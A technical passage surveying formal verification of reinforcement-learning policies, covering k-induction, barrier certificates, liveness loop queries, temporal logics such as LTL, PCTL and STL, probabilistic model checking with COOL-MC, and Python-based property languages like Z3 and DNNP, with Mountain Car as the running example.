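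Bounded model checking is therefore better at finding violations than at ruling them out. Kazak and colleagues found that depth 2 was often enough to find one. Hardware engineers often stop at a bounded depth too, according to *Neural Model Checking* (2024), because a full check of even a small circuit module can take days.

### "Never", at any depth

Proving that no run of any length reaches a bad state requires induction. Ordinary induction shows that the initial states are safe and that no safe state leads to a bad one. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck developed a stronger version for SAT solvers in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*. This version, k-induction, has two parts:

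- **Base case:** no run has a bad state among its first k states. This is bounded model checking at depth k.
- **Inductive step:** no sequence of k safe states, starting anywhere, leads to a bad state.

The query for the inductive step drops the initial-state condition:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ₊₁: T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ, xₖ₊₁) ∧ ¬B(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(xₖ) ∧ B(xₖ₊₁)

The symbol ¬ means "not". If neither query has a solution, the property holds for runs of any length. *Temporal Induction and SAT-Solving* (Sörensson, 2010) explains that the first k states are safe and any k safe states in a row must be followed by another, so every later state is safe too. If the inductive step does have a solution, the property may or may not hold, because the sequence may start in a state that no run reaches.

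A system with four states shows the difference. It starts in state 0, its transitions are 0→1, 1→0, 2→3 and 3→3, and state 3 is bad. Every run alternates between 0 and 1, so the system is safe.

- **Ordinary induction fails.** State 2 is safe but leads to state 3. No run reaches state 2, but the inductive step does not take this into account.
- **2-induction succeeds.** States 0 and 1 are safe, which settles the base case. For the inductive step to fail, two safe states would have to lead to state 3. The second of them would have to be state 2, and no state leads to state 2.
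- **A stronger invariant succeeds at once.** The set {0, 1} contains the initial state, no transition leaves it, and state 3 is outside it. Ordinary induction proves that every run stays in {0, 1}, which implies that no run reaches state 3.

Induction at greater depth can also prove the Mountain Car claim that the velocity never exceeds 0.065 between positions −0.6 and −0.4, which a one-step argument could not. The equations imply that a car breaking the claim must have been moving fast all the way from the left wall. Its position 20 steps earlier would have to be beyond the wall, where there are no valid states. The inductive step therefore succeeds at depth 20 for every policy, provided that the solver can handle the cosine or a close approximation of it.

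A loop among unreachable states can make k-induction fail at every depth. If the four-state system also had the transition 2→2, the sequence 2, 2, …, 2, 3 would break the inductive step however large k was. Sörensson describes the remedy of requiring all states in the sequence to differ. This doesn't miss any safety violations, because if a path to a bad state visits some state twice, cutting out the detour leaves a shorter path to the same bad state. With this condition, k-induction eventually settles every safety property of a finite system. That isn't guaranteed for a system with continuous states, where a sequence can go on indefinitely without repeating a state.

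### Finding an invariant when states are continuous

For the four-state system, anyone can see that {0, 1} is the right invariant. For continuous states, someone has to find a region with the same three features: it contains every initial state, it contains no bad state, and no transition leaves it. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for a polynomial E that describes such a region:

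- E(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s;
- E(s) > 0 for every bad state s;
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the system can move from s to s′.

A run starts with E at or below 0, and E never rises, so the run can't reach a bad state. A function like E is called a barrier certificate. In one example, a controller must keep a pendulum upright. The pendulum starts within 20° of vertical and must stay within 90°, with similar limits on its angular velocity.

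Zhu and colleagues found existing verifiers ineffective for neural controllers over unlimited time, so they searched for a simple program that imitates the network and verified that instead. For the pendulum, the program computes the action as −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular velocity. A constraint solver then found a barrier certificate for the program. If the solver finds none, their method uses counterexamples to improve the program and tries again.

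The proof doesn't carry over to the network, which may act differently from the program. So when the network runs, a monitor predicts the next state for each action the network proposes. If that state lies outside the invariant, the program's action replaces the network's. The pendulum network never needed correction in simulation, and across the experiments monitoring typically added a few percent to the running time.

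Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the network and had the user guide the search. Their tool, whiRL 2.0, alternates between bounded model checking and k-induction. It can also look for invariants by binary search, once the user has chosen the output property and the inputs to vary. For example, Aurora should never lower its sending rate when network conditions are excellent, but earlier work had shown that it sometimes does. The tool searched for the largest possible decrease, calling the verifier once per step, and found a bound within seconds. This bound applies to single decisions, but it can help prove claims about longer runs.

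Later work has trained neural networks to serve as barrier certificates. Proving that such a network meets the three conditions is another verification problem, and Marzari and colleagues conclude that these methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". Some recent variants produce a certificate that is valid only with high probability.

### "Eventually" as a search for a loop

A finite trace can't refute a liveness property. But if a trace returns to an earlier state, it describes an infinite run, because the system can go round the same loop forever. Let G(x) mean that x is a good state, such as one where the car is at the flag. Kazak and colleagues, and later Eliyahu and colleagues, search for a violation with this query:

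∃ x₁, …, xₖ: I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ) ∧ (xₖ = x₁ ∨ … ∨ xₖ = xₖ₋₁)

If a Mountain Car policy always does nothing and the car starts at rest at exactly −π/6 (about −0.5236), the slope term is zero and the car stays there forever. The query finds this loop at depth 2. whiRL also found a loop at depth 2 in Aurora. Under excellent network conditions, the policy kept lowering its rate to the minimum and then stayed there.

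In a system with finitely many states, this search finds a violation whenever one exists, provided it goes deep enough. Biere, Artho and Schuppan explain that if such a system has a violation, it has one in the shape of a lasso, a path that leads into a loop. With continuous states, a run can avoid the good states forever without repeating a state. For example, if the do-nothing car starts slightly away from the bottom, it rocks back and forth, generally without returning to exactly the same position and velocity. Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such violations.

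A counter in the state also rules out loops. The video policy Pensieve takes as input the number of video segments left to download, which falls at every step, so no state can recur. For such systems, Eliyahu and colleagues drop the loop condition and search for a run with no good state from step l to step k. They call the property being checked bounded liveness, and it sets a deadline for reaching a good state.

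Amir and colleagues also drop the initial-state condition. The solver then searches for k consecutive states, starting anywhere, none of which is good. If no such sequence exists, every run reaches a good state within k steps and keeps returning to good states for as long as it lasts. This also rules out violations without loops. If the solver finds such a sequence, the result is inconclusive and k has to increase.

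They proved one Aurora property at depth 2 within seconds. Their text says that the rate eventually increases under excellent conditions, but the original formula in Eliyahu and colleagues' paper only requires that the rate eventually change, and whiRL had already refuted the stronger claim. A second proof, that the rate eventually decreases under poor conditions, took about 4.5 hours at depth 5, but the whiRL team later confirmed that this result was a mistake.

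### What happens if the formula assumes that no state repeats?

Yang and colleagues write liveness differently, with "no state repeats" as part of the precondition. In their formula, every run that obeys the transitions and never repeats a state must contain a good action at some point.

If a policy is stuck in a state b, where it takes a bad action that leads back to b, its only run is b, b, b, …, and that run violates the property.

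1. At depth 1, the run consists of b alone. No state repeats and the action is bad, so the formula is false and the solver reports a violation.
2. At depth 2, the run is b, b. The precondition requires the second state to differ from the first, but the only possible second state is b. No run meets the precondition, so the formula is true and the property counts as proved.
3. The same happens at every greater depth.

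The assumption therefore hides the violation at every depth above 1. The correct answer at depth 1 helps little, because the formula is also false at that depth for a policy that starts with one bad action and then does everything right. The assumption also hides a longer loop once the depth exceeds the number of different states the run visits. In a system with n states, every policy passes at depth n + 1, because no run can visit that many different states.

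The three approaches differ only in what they require of a sequence of k states that are all not good:

| Query | Further condition | Policy stuck in one state | Policy that succeeds, but only after more than k steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliyahu and colleagues | The last state equals an earlier one | Found from depth 2 | Not reported |
| Amir and colleagues | None | Found at every depth | Reported, so k has to increase |
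| Yang and colleagues, negated | No state equals an earlier one | Hidden from depth 2 | Reported as a violation |

This is an inference from the printed formula, not a test of Yang and colleagues' software. Their sample liveness script has a similar condition, requiring the last state to differ from all earlier ones, and it has the same effect on the stuck policy. The ban on repeated states may come from k-induction for safety, where it is harmless, but for liveness the repetition is itself the violation.

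### Reachable sets

A reach-avoid task, such as getting to the flag without touching the left wall, can also be written as an unrolled query. A violation is then a run of k steps that either never enters the goal set or enters the bad set first. Alternatively, a tool can compute reachable sets. It starts with the set of all initial states, computes a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats this for each step. This proves the task if no set touches the bad set before the goal and the last set lies entirely inside the goal.

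These sets are usually larger than the true ones. Suppose the car starts at rest between −0.6 and −0.4 and pushes right. By the equations, its next velocity is between about 0.0001 and 0.0016, and its next position is between −0.5984 and −0.3999. A tool that stores only a range for each variable adds the velocity range to the range of starting positions and gets −0.5999 to −0.3984, because the ranges don't record that the car gains more speed the further left it starts. The error is small after one step, but it carries into the next, and Marzari and colleagues note that the results become more conservative as the time horizon grows. Splitting the initial set into smaller pieces helps but takes more computation.

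A satisfiable query comes with a specific run that someone can replay in the simulator, whereas an overlap between a computed reachable set and the bad set may come from a real danger or just the approximation. However, tools for reachable sets can often handle cosines directly, while most network verifiers accept only linear or piecewise-linear constraints.

### Joining subtasks to cover unlimited time

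Reachable sets alone cover a limited number of steps. Wang and Zhu, in *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks*, extend them to tasks that never end with a framework called VEL-∞. One of their examples is a shuttle version of Mountain Car, in which the car must drive back and forth between the two peaks forever. The framework splits this task into two subtasks, left to right and right to left. Each subtask has a precondition, which is the region where it starts, and a postcondition, which is the region where it must end. The method then works as follows:

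1. Train a neural policy for the first subtask.
2. Replace it with a simpler policy that imitates it. At each time step, the simpler policy computes the action as a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant, with separate weights for each time step.
3. Compute the reachable sets of the simpler policy. Check that all of them satisfy the safety condition and that the last one lies inside the postcondition.
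4. Use this last set as the precondition of the next subtask, and repeat the procedure.
5. At the end of the cycle, check that the final set lies inside the set where the cycle began.

The last check extends the proof to unlimited time. After one round trip, the car is back in a state to which the same proof applies, so it can complete another. This is induction with a whole cycle as the step. The car may pass through many kinds of states on the way, but the invariant only has to hold at the end of each cycle.

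Wang and Zhu obtained verified policies for eight tasks in six environments, including the shuttle. As in Zhu and colleagues' work, the proof covers the simpler policy, not the neural network. In a task where an agent moves through a ring of rooms, one of the neural policies ran into a wall, while the simpler policy that replaced it passed verification.

### Where the transition model comes from

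All these proofs depend on T. For Mountain Car, the equations come from the documentation. For Aurora, Eliyahu and colleagues wrote constraints on how the window of measurements shifts and left the network's response mostly unconstrained. If nobody knows the dynamics, Zhu and colleagues suggest inferring them from experiments, but then the proof is only as reliable as the inferred model.

Suppose the real four-state system can also move from 1 to 2, but the model omits this transition. Both 2-induction and the invariant {0, 1} still yield a proof, yet the real system can go 0, 1, 2, 3 and end in the bad state. The opposite error is safer, because if the model contains the transition 1→2 and the real system does not, the solver returns a false alarm, which someone can expose by trying to replay it on the real system.

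T can include randomness in the environment if the range of that randomness is limited. Wang and Zhu assume a bounded disturbance at each step, and their proof covers every value within the bounds. Without such a limit, almost any state may be reachable with some tiny probability, so a claim of "never" is likely to fail. Probabilistic methods instead estimate or bound the probability of a violation. Yang and colleagues state that their tool can't handle randomness or unknown environments in properties over several steps. They suggest over-approximation for randomness and building a model of the environment when it is unknown.

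Liveness needs more care because T records which steps are possible, not how likely they are. Suppose a car is stuck in mud and has a 50% chance of breaking free at each step. It will escape with probability 1, but a loop query still returns the run in which it stays stuck forever.

A policy can also be random. The original Pensieve produces a probability for each bitrate, but whiRL only handles deterministic policies, so Eliyahu and colleagues verified a version that always picks the bitrate with the highest score. A proof for that version does not cover a deployed policy that samples its bitrate from those probabilities.

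## What do temporal logics add, and what do they cost?

Someone writing a solver query over several steps has to choose how many steps to cover, spell out every transition, and write different queries for "never" and "eventually". A temporal logic has an operator for each of these words, so the writer can state a claim about whole traces in one line and leave the checking method to a tool.

### Linear temporal logic

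Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic, or LTL, in 1977. Its building blocks are atomic propositions, which are statements that are either true or false in a given state. Four are enough for the Mountain Car examples:

- `flag`: the position is at least 0.5;
- `wall`: the position is −1.2, the lowest possible value;
- `crossing`: the position is in [−0.60, −0.40] and the velocity is in [0.03, 0.07];
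- `left`: the policy pushes left in this state.

A labelling function maps each state to the propositions that are true in it, which turns a trace of numbers into a trace of labels. Formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and with four temporal operators:

| Operator | Written | True at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| Next | X p | p is true at the following step |
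| Always | G p | p is true at this step and at every later one |
| Eventually | F p | p is true at this step or at some later one |
| Until | p U q | q is true at this step or a later one, and p is true at every step before that |

Many papers write ○, □ and ◇ instead of X, G and F. The Mountain Car claims become:

| Claim | Formula |
|---|---|
| Avoidance: the car never touches the left wall | G ¬wall |
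| Reachability: the car reaches the flag | F flag |
| Reach-avoid: the car reaches the flag without touching the wall first | ¬wall U flag |
| Response: whenever the car touches the wall, it later reaches the flag | G (wall → F flag) |
| The running rule | G (crossing → ¬left) |

The formula for the running rule is much shorter than the solver query, mostly because the numbers are now in the definition of `crossing`. It also states the desired behaviour directly, so the writer doesn't have to negate it by hand. It covers only states on traces from the starting positions, so a policy that pushes left only at the unreachable velocity of 0.068 fails the query but satisfies the formula.

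"Until" is the hardest operator to use. Its two sides are easy to mix up. De Giacomo and Vardi define it correctly in symbols in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, but swap the sides when they explain it in words. The formula p U q also requires q to happen, so ¬wall U flag is false for a car that avoids the wall but never reaches the flag. A weaker version, W, drops this requirement. It suits rules such as "the robot does not enter before someone unlocks the door", which a robot that waits forever should satisfy. Neither version restricts what happens after q, so a robot that reaches its goal and then drives into a wall satisfies ¬wall U goal.

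If q is already true at the first step, p doesn't matter. Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, ran into this problem when they turned 24 dangerous highway scenarios from a safety standard into formulas. Their early versions did not require a scenario to start safely, so most of the formulas were trivially true of certain traces, such as those in which the vehicles were in danger from the start.

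The rule "the car touches the wall at most once" can be written as ¬F (wall ∧ X F wall), where F means "eventually" and X means "at the next step". The X is needed because "eventually" includes the present step. Without it, a single touch makes both occurrences of `wall` true, so the formula forbids touching the wall at all. The table of common patterns in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, gives the version without X.

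### Finite and infinite traces

Pnueli's logic describes infinite traces, but a Mountain Car episode ends after at most 200 steps. De Giacomo and Vardi study the same formulas on finite traces, where some of them change their meaning:

- **X p** is false at the last step, whatever p is, because there is no next step. The formula G (left → X ¬left), which forbids two pushes to the left in a row, therefore fails on an episode that ends with a single push to the left. A "weak next" operator, which is always true at the last step, solves this.
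- **F flag** means that the car reaches the flag before the trace ends. The length of the episode acts as a deadline.
- **G F p** means on an infinite trace that p keeps becoming true forever. On a finite trace it only means that p is true at the last step. **F G p**, which normally means that p becomes true and stays true, has the same meaning on a finite trace.

The endless shuttle version of Mountain Car is written in LTL as G F left_peak ∧ G F right_peak. No policy can satisfy this formula on finite traces, because the car would have to be on both peaks at the last step.

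De Giacomo and colleagues argue that researchers have often failed to distinguish between finite and infinite traces. They checked 18 patterns from business-process modelling and found that 17 keep their meaning if you extend the finite trace with an "end" event that repeats forever. The exception is the pattern for "task b never comes directly after task a". On finite traces, it also forbids a process from ending with task a, for the same reason that the formula about two pushes to the left goes wrong.

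### From a formula to an answer

Model checking is the automatic check of a formula against every trace of a system. For the rule that the car touches the wall at most once, it works like this:

1. **Label the states.** The tool evaluates the propositions in each state. This rule needs only `wall`.
2. **Turn the formula into an automaton.** An automaton is a simple machine that reads the labels one by one and changes its internal state. This one needs three internal states, for no touch, one touch, and two or more touches. Tools usually translate the negated formula, so that the automaton accepts exactly the traces that violate the rule.
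3. **Combine it with the policy and the environment.** Each state of the combined system, called the product, is a pair of a car state and an automaton state. The policy and the equations determine the next car state, whose label determines the next automaton state. The same position and velocity can appear in several pairs, because the car may or may not have touched the wall before.
4. **Search for a violation.** If the search reaches a pair with two or more touches, the path to it is a counterexample. If it visits every reachable pair without finding one, the rule holds.

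To check a liveness claim on infinite traces, the tool looks for a reachable loop that violates the claim, as in the loop queries for solvers. Neither case needs a depth limit if the number of states is finite.

The automaton supplies memory, but it may need many states to do so. Suppose a robot has to visit ten places in any order. The automaton has to remember which places the robot has already visited, and ten places have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets. Twenty places have more than a million. In general, according to De Giacomo and colleagues, translating a formula into an automaton takes an exponential step, and making the automaton deterministic, so that each label leads to exactly one next state, takes another. The product can then have as many states as the number of system states times the number of automaton states, which is why Marzari and colleagues warn that it can be exponentially larger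 than the original system.

The system's own states are often the bigger problem. Variables such as position and velocity are continuous, so a tool first has to divide their ranges into a finite number of intervals. Ten intervals per variable give 100 boxes for Mountain Car, which has two variables, and a billion for Aurora, which has nine inputs.

### Several possible futures

An LTL formula describes one trace at a time, while a formula in computation tree logic (CTL) describes the tree of all possible futures from a state. CTL puts a quantifier in front of each temporal operator, either A for "on every path" or E for "on some path". For example, AG EF charger means that wherever a robot goes, it can still get back to its charger. LTL cannot express this because a trace records only what happens, not what else could have happened. De Giacomo and Vardi make the same point about whether an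 action is available.

A deterministic policy in Mountain Car has only one future from each state, so A and E mean the same thing. But branches appear when a tool groups states together. *Trainify*, by Jin, Tian and colleagues, divides the state space into boxes and trains the policy on boxes rather than exact states. The policy's four inputs are the lower and upper bounds of the position and the velocity, so it takes the same action everywhere in a box.

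In one of the paper's examples, the box covers positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02, and the policy accelerates to the right by 0.001. One step later, the position is between 0 and 0.22 and, by the equations, the velocity is between −0.0015 and 0.0189. (The paper gives −0.0035 to 0.0165, which leaves out some real next states.) Every box that overlaps both the position and velocity ranges counts as a possible successor.

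Jin and colleagues write their properties in ACTL, the fragment of CTL that has only the quantifier A and allows "not" only in front of propositions. The box model includes every real move and may also include impossible ones, like the approximate transitions in solver queries, so a claim that is true on every path in the model is true of every real run. A claim with E could be true in the model but false of the real system, because the only path that satisfies it might be an impossible one.

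They check two properties for Mountain Car:

- AF (p > 0.45): the car eventually reaches the target.
- AG (|p − 0.2| < 0.05 → v > 0.02): whenever the car is within 0.05 of position 0.2, its velocity is above 0.02.

If a check fails, the tool splits the boxes where it failed, trains the policy further and checks again. This can take many rounds, as the box in the example shows. The box is one of its own successors, so the model contains a path on which the car stays in it forever, and a claim that the car eventually reaches the target fails. Jin and colleagues split the box in half by position, but the loop remains because a car at 0.05 with velocity 0.01 is still in the same half one step later. The tool splits only the variables that appear in the formula, so for this property the velocity intervals have to be narrow from the start.

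Jin and colleagues checked 16 combinations of box-trained network and property across six control tasks, and proved that the property held in all 16. For networks trained in the usual way, the reachability tool Verisig 2.0 proved 8 of the 16. Verisig 2.0 didn't support the property in six of the other eight cases, so the comparison partly reflects what the tools can express. Simulations found violations in three of the 16 cases with ordinary networks and in none with box-trained ones.

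The size of the network hardly affects the checking time, because the tool only needs the network's action for each box. Checking that the car reaches the target took about 27 seconds for a Mountain Car network with two layers of 16 units and 29 seconds for one with two layers of 200. Verisig 2.0 took 46 and 3,709 seconds on the ordinary networks. But the method cannot check a policy already trained on exact states, since such a policy may take different actions within a single box.

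### Adding probabilities

If the environment or the policy is random, "on every path" is often too strict. For the car stuck in mud, AF free is false, even though the car escapes with probability 1. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces the quantifier with a bound on probability, so P≥1 (F free) is true.

A typical requirement is:

P≥0.99 (¬collision U≤50 goal)

The formula P≥0.99 (¬collision U≤50 goal) means that, with probability at least 0.99, the system reaches the goal within 50 steps and has no collision before that. The remaining 1% covers collisions and late arrivals together, so a policy that collides in 1% of runs passes if it reaches the goal in time in all the others. If collisions are much worse than delays, the writer needs a separate bound, such as P≤0.0001 (F≤50 collision).

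*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a small model of medical treatment to show how a tool computes such probabilities. At the first step, treatment a0 cures the patient with probability 0.3 and otherwise leads to a second stage, where the same treatment works with probability 0.8. A policy that always chooses a0 has a survival probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. Treatment a1 at the first step leads to the second stage with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6, so a policy that starts with a1 has a survival probability of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Only the first policy satisfies P≥0.8 (F survived).

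For a claim with a deadline of k steps, the same calculation runs backwards from the deadline. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the probability of failing within k steps recursively. It is 1 if the system has already failed, and 0 if it has not failed and no steps are left. Otherwise, it is the average probability of failing within k − 1 steps from each possible next state, weighted by how likely that state is.

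### Checking the probabilities of a learned policy

The tool COOL-MC (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) applies this kind of calculation to trained neural networks. The user supplies a trained policy, a PCTL formula, and a model of the environment in PRISM, a language for probabilistic systems. The model lists the possible actions in each state and the probabilities of the next states. COOL-MC starts at the initial state, runs the network to get its action, adds only the states that can follow that action, and repeats this for each new state. The result is a Markov chain, a random process in which no choices are left. Storm, an existing model checker, computes the probability from this chain.

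The tool uses only the network's actions, so the network's structure doesn't matter. The Markov chain is also smaller than the full model. In a task where an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid, the full model had 1.1 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. Fixing the policy left 29 million transitions, which Storm could handle. Building the chain took 52 minutes, and checking it took less than 4. The method also worked on an 11 × 11 grid but failed on a 12 × 12 grid.

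Gross later applied COOL-MC to a public benchmark for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its 716 patient states are clusters from about 17,000 hospital records, and its 25 actions combine five doses of fluids with five doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. In this model, a patient survives with probability 0.8751 under the best possible policy and 0.633 under the worst. The trained network matched the optimum exactly, as expected, because Gross first trained it to imitate an optimal policy and then replaced every suboptimal action during further training.

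A policy can score perfectly on this formula and still base its decisions on the wrong inputs. Gross found that the previous dose of fluids was the most important input in 93.4% of the states. The network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose rather than respond to the patient's condition, and that strategy could fail on patients outside the model.

COOL-MC needs discrete states and actions, and a policy without memory of earlier steps. Bacci and Parker handle continuous states and policies that choose their actions at random. They group states into regions and compute a range for the probability of each action in a region, which gives them an upper bound on the probability of failure. The policy passes if this bound is below the acceptable level, but a higher bound may only mean that the regions are too coarse.

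### Deadlines and real-valued signals

*Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, by Maler and Ničković, introduced signal temporal logic (STL) for quantities that vary continuously, such as speed or distance. A comparison such as "v > 5" can appear directly in an STL formula, and each temporal operator can have a time interval. Reimann and colleagues give the example G[2,3] (v > 5), which means that v stays above 5 between two and three time units from now. In a more realistic example from Maler and Ničković, a signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units after a trigger and stay there for at least 300.

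The intervals also show how much of a trace a tool needs before it can evaluate a formula. *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) computes this length by adding the upper limits of nested operators. For G[0,20] F[1,6] p, the tool needs the next 26 time units of the trace.

STL formulas can also have a score, called robustness, which measures how clearly a trace satisfies or violates them. Take G[0,3] (distance > 1), "always within steps 0 to 3, distance above 1", on four values:

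| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Distance − 1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

"Always" requires the condition to hold at every step, so the score is the minimum of the last row, and the trace satisfies the formula by a margin of 0.2. If the distance at step 2 were 0.7, the score would be −0.3 and the trace would violate the formula. "Eventually" takes the maximum instead, "and" the minimum, "or" the maximum, and "not" reverses the sign. For p U q, the tool takes the smallest margin up to each moment at which q could happen, then takes the largest of these values.

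*Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (2023) counts a score of exactly 0 as true. This fits comparisons with "at least" but not with "above", since a distance of exactly 1 scores 0 on the requirement "above 1" but doesn't meet it. The score also depends on the sampling. *RTAMT* (2020), which presents a tool for computing scores while a system runs, assumes for continuous time that a signal keeps its value until the next sample, so the tool would miss a dip between two samples.

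*Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes the score as roughly how far a signal can change before the formula switches between true and false. It does not measure danger, so a clear violation can get a score close to zero. Suppose a Mountain Car policy at position −0.5 and velocity 0.05 scores pushing left 0.3 higher than any other action, which clearly breaks the running rule. The rule "crossing implies not left" is the same as "not crossing or not left", so its score is the larger of two margins. The margin for "not left" is −0.3. The margin for "not crossing" is −0.02, because changing the velocity by 0.02 would take the car out of the region. The score is therefore −0.02, which looks like a near miss. Measuring velocity in different units would also change the score, since the formula compares velocities with positions and action scores.

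Despite these limits, a number gives a training algorithm more information than "true" or "false". Manganaris and colleagues describe several methods that use robustness as a reward. Robustness can also help with verification. In 2023 work by Hashemi and colleagues, which the survey covers, a neural network computes the robustness of the trace from each initial state. A standard network verifier can then check whether any initial state has a negative score.

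### How widely do people use these logics on learned policies?

Two surveys from 2026 suggest that most current work does not focus on the more expressive logics. Manganaris and colleagues find that methods based on a finite set of grouped states support the widest range of temporal formulas. But these methods have attracted less attention than more scalable ones, because the number of grouped states explodes and a faithful finite model is unrealistic for most robots. Reachability methods scale better but mostly handle reach-avoid claims, although some now support STL. Barrier certificates and similar functions scale better still, but they only show that a system stays within a region or settles down.

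Only one entry in Marzari and colleagues' table of verification methods lists temporal logic as its approach. That method works on a simplified version of the network, gives a probabilistic guarantee, and is only partly ready for use on trained policies. Claims over several steps also have no standard benchmarks, which makes the methods hard to compare.

### Who defines the propositions?

A formula such as G ¬wall is easy to read, but its meaning depends on how `wall` is defined. Mountain Car keeps the car's position at or above −1.2. If someone defines `wall` as "position < −1.2", the proposition is never true, so every policy satisfies G ¬wall, even one that hits the wall in every episode. The model checker would report a proof, and the mistake would not be visible in the formula.

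Published work contains smaller mismatches. Jin and colleagues describe their second Mountain Car property as a requirement on the car's speed, but the formula uses velocity, which is negative when the car moves left. A car that rolls back past position 0.2 at high speed therefore fits the description but violates the formula. They also define the target as p ≥ 0.45 in one place and p > 0.45 in another, while the standard version puts the flag at 0.5.

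In the sepsis study, the model checker receives only state numbers, so Gross had to define medical terms from 47 measurements. The label `high_sofa` marks states whose organ-failure score is above the 75th percentile. The formula ¬high_sofa U survived has a maximum probability of 0.4667, which Gross presents as the best chance of surviving without severe organ failure. That probability depends on the cut-off. It is a medical question whether the 75th percentile is the right boundary for "severe", and Gross notes that medical interpretation is outside the study's expertise.

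COOL-MC's users must also make sure that the PRISM model matches the policy's training environment. Gross and colleagues state that the tool assumes no formal relation between the two. If `collision` refers to the wrong grid cells in the PRISM model, the tool computes an exact probability for the wrong event.

*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) notes that much of the literature on reinforcement learning with temporal logic assumes that the system can observe the propositions, perfectly or with some noise. In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual practice of treating the labelling function as a black box. They argue that this invites errors, makes formulas harder to reuse, and undermines the main advantage of logic, that people can interpret it.

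An alternative is to define propositions inside the formula. For a warehouse robot that has to pick up a particular box, the proposition "at the box" becomes (x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ id = "H123" ∧ weight < 10. An SMT solver evaluates this expression directly, so it needs no separate code, and readers can see every threshold. The formula gets longer, and someone still has to choose r and the weight limit. Some kinds of arithmetic and data also lack good solvers.

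This approach works only if the system knows x, y and the weight. If a camera has to recognise the box, the label comes from another learned model that makes mistakes. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) therefore replaces true-or-false labels with a probability for each proposition. Even rare mistakes add up over a trace. If a collision detector has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step, about 5% of 50-step runs contain at least one. A policy that never collides would then appear to fail the requirement of 99% success within 50 steps.

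## How does a property language based on Python work?

Several research groups have built property languages that look like Python. There are three ways to borrow from it:

- **Overload its operators.** The property is an ordinary Python program, and a library redefines operators such as `<=` so that they build formulas instead of comparing numbers. The Python interface of Microsoft's solver Z3 does this.
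- **Reinterpret its source code.** The property follows Python's grammar, but a tool reads the text and gives parts of it a new meaning. Two examples are DNNP, a language for properties of neural networks in general, and Verse, a library for scenarios with several cars or drones.
- **Write a separate parser.** The text looks like Python but follows a grammar of its own. DRLP, the language that Yang and colleagues designed for reinforcement learning, mostly works this way.

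### Operators that build formulas

In Z3's interface, `velocity <= 0.07` creates a formula if `velocity` is a solver variable. This program checks the toy policy that always pushes in the direction of travel against the running rule:

```python
from z3 import *

position, velocity = Reals("position velocity")
left, idle, right = -velocity, 0, velocity

s = Solver()
s.add(position >= -0.60, position <= -0.40)
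s.add(velocity >= 0.03, velocity <= 0.07)
s.add(left >= idle, left >= right)   # violation
print(s.check())
```

It prints `unsat`, so the rule holds. The writer can also use Python loops and functions, so a query over 20 steps needs one loop instead of 20 copies of the transition constraints.

However, Python classes can't redefine `and`, `or` and `not`. To evaluate `a and b`, Python first converts `a` to true or false, because it evaluates `b` only if `a` is true. A class can influence this conversion, but the result can't be a formula. Chained comparisons have the same problem, since Python treats `-0.60 <= position <= -0.40` as two comparisons joined by `and`.

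By default, Python counts an object as true. If a library redefines the comparisons and nothing else, the chained comparison silently becomes `position <= -0.40`, and the solver searches a region that stretches past the left wall. Z3 avoids this by refusing to convert most formulas, so the program stops with an error. Equalities are an exception, because Python needs a true-or-false answer when it looks for an object in a list. Z3 converts an equality to true only if both sides are the same expression, which leads to these results:

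| The writer types | Z3 receives |
|---|---|
| `position == -0.5 and velocity == 0` | `position == -0.5` |
| `position == -0.5 or velocity == 0` | `velocity == 0` |
| `not (velocity == 0)` | `True` |

None of these lines produces an error. The writer has to use the functions `And`, `Or` and `Not` instead. Python's `if` and `max` also need a true-or-false value, so a ReLU unit has to be written as `If(z > 0, z, 0)` rather than `max(0, z)`.

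### DNNP: reading the source before running it

DNNP belongs to DNNV, a toolkit that gives many neural-network verifiers a common front end. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, describe the problem it addresses. The 13 verifiers they cover accepted few of the same formats, and two had their properties hard-coded. DNNV takes a network in the ONNX format, a property in DNNP and the name of a verifier. The running rule could look like this:

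```python
from dnnv.properties import *
import numpy as np

N = Network("N")
low = np.array([[-0.60, 0.03]])
high = np.array([[-0.40, 0.07]])

Forall(
    x,
    Implies(
        low <= x <= high,
        argmax(N(x)) != 0,
    ),
)
```

In DNNP, `Network("N")` stands for the policy, and the user supplies the policy's file when running the tool. `Forall` and `Implies` express "for every x, if P(x) then Q(N(x))" without negation. According to the DNNV project page, imports and variables are optional, but the property expression is required and comes last.

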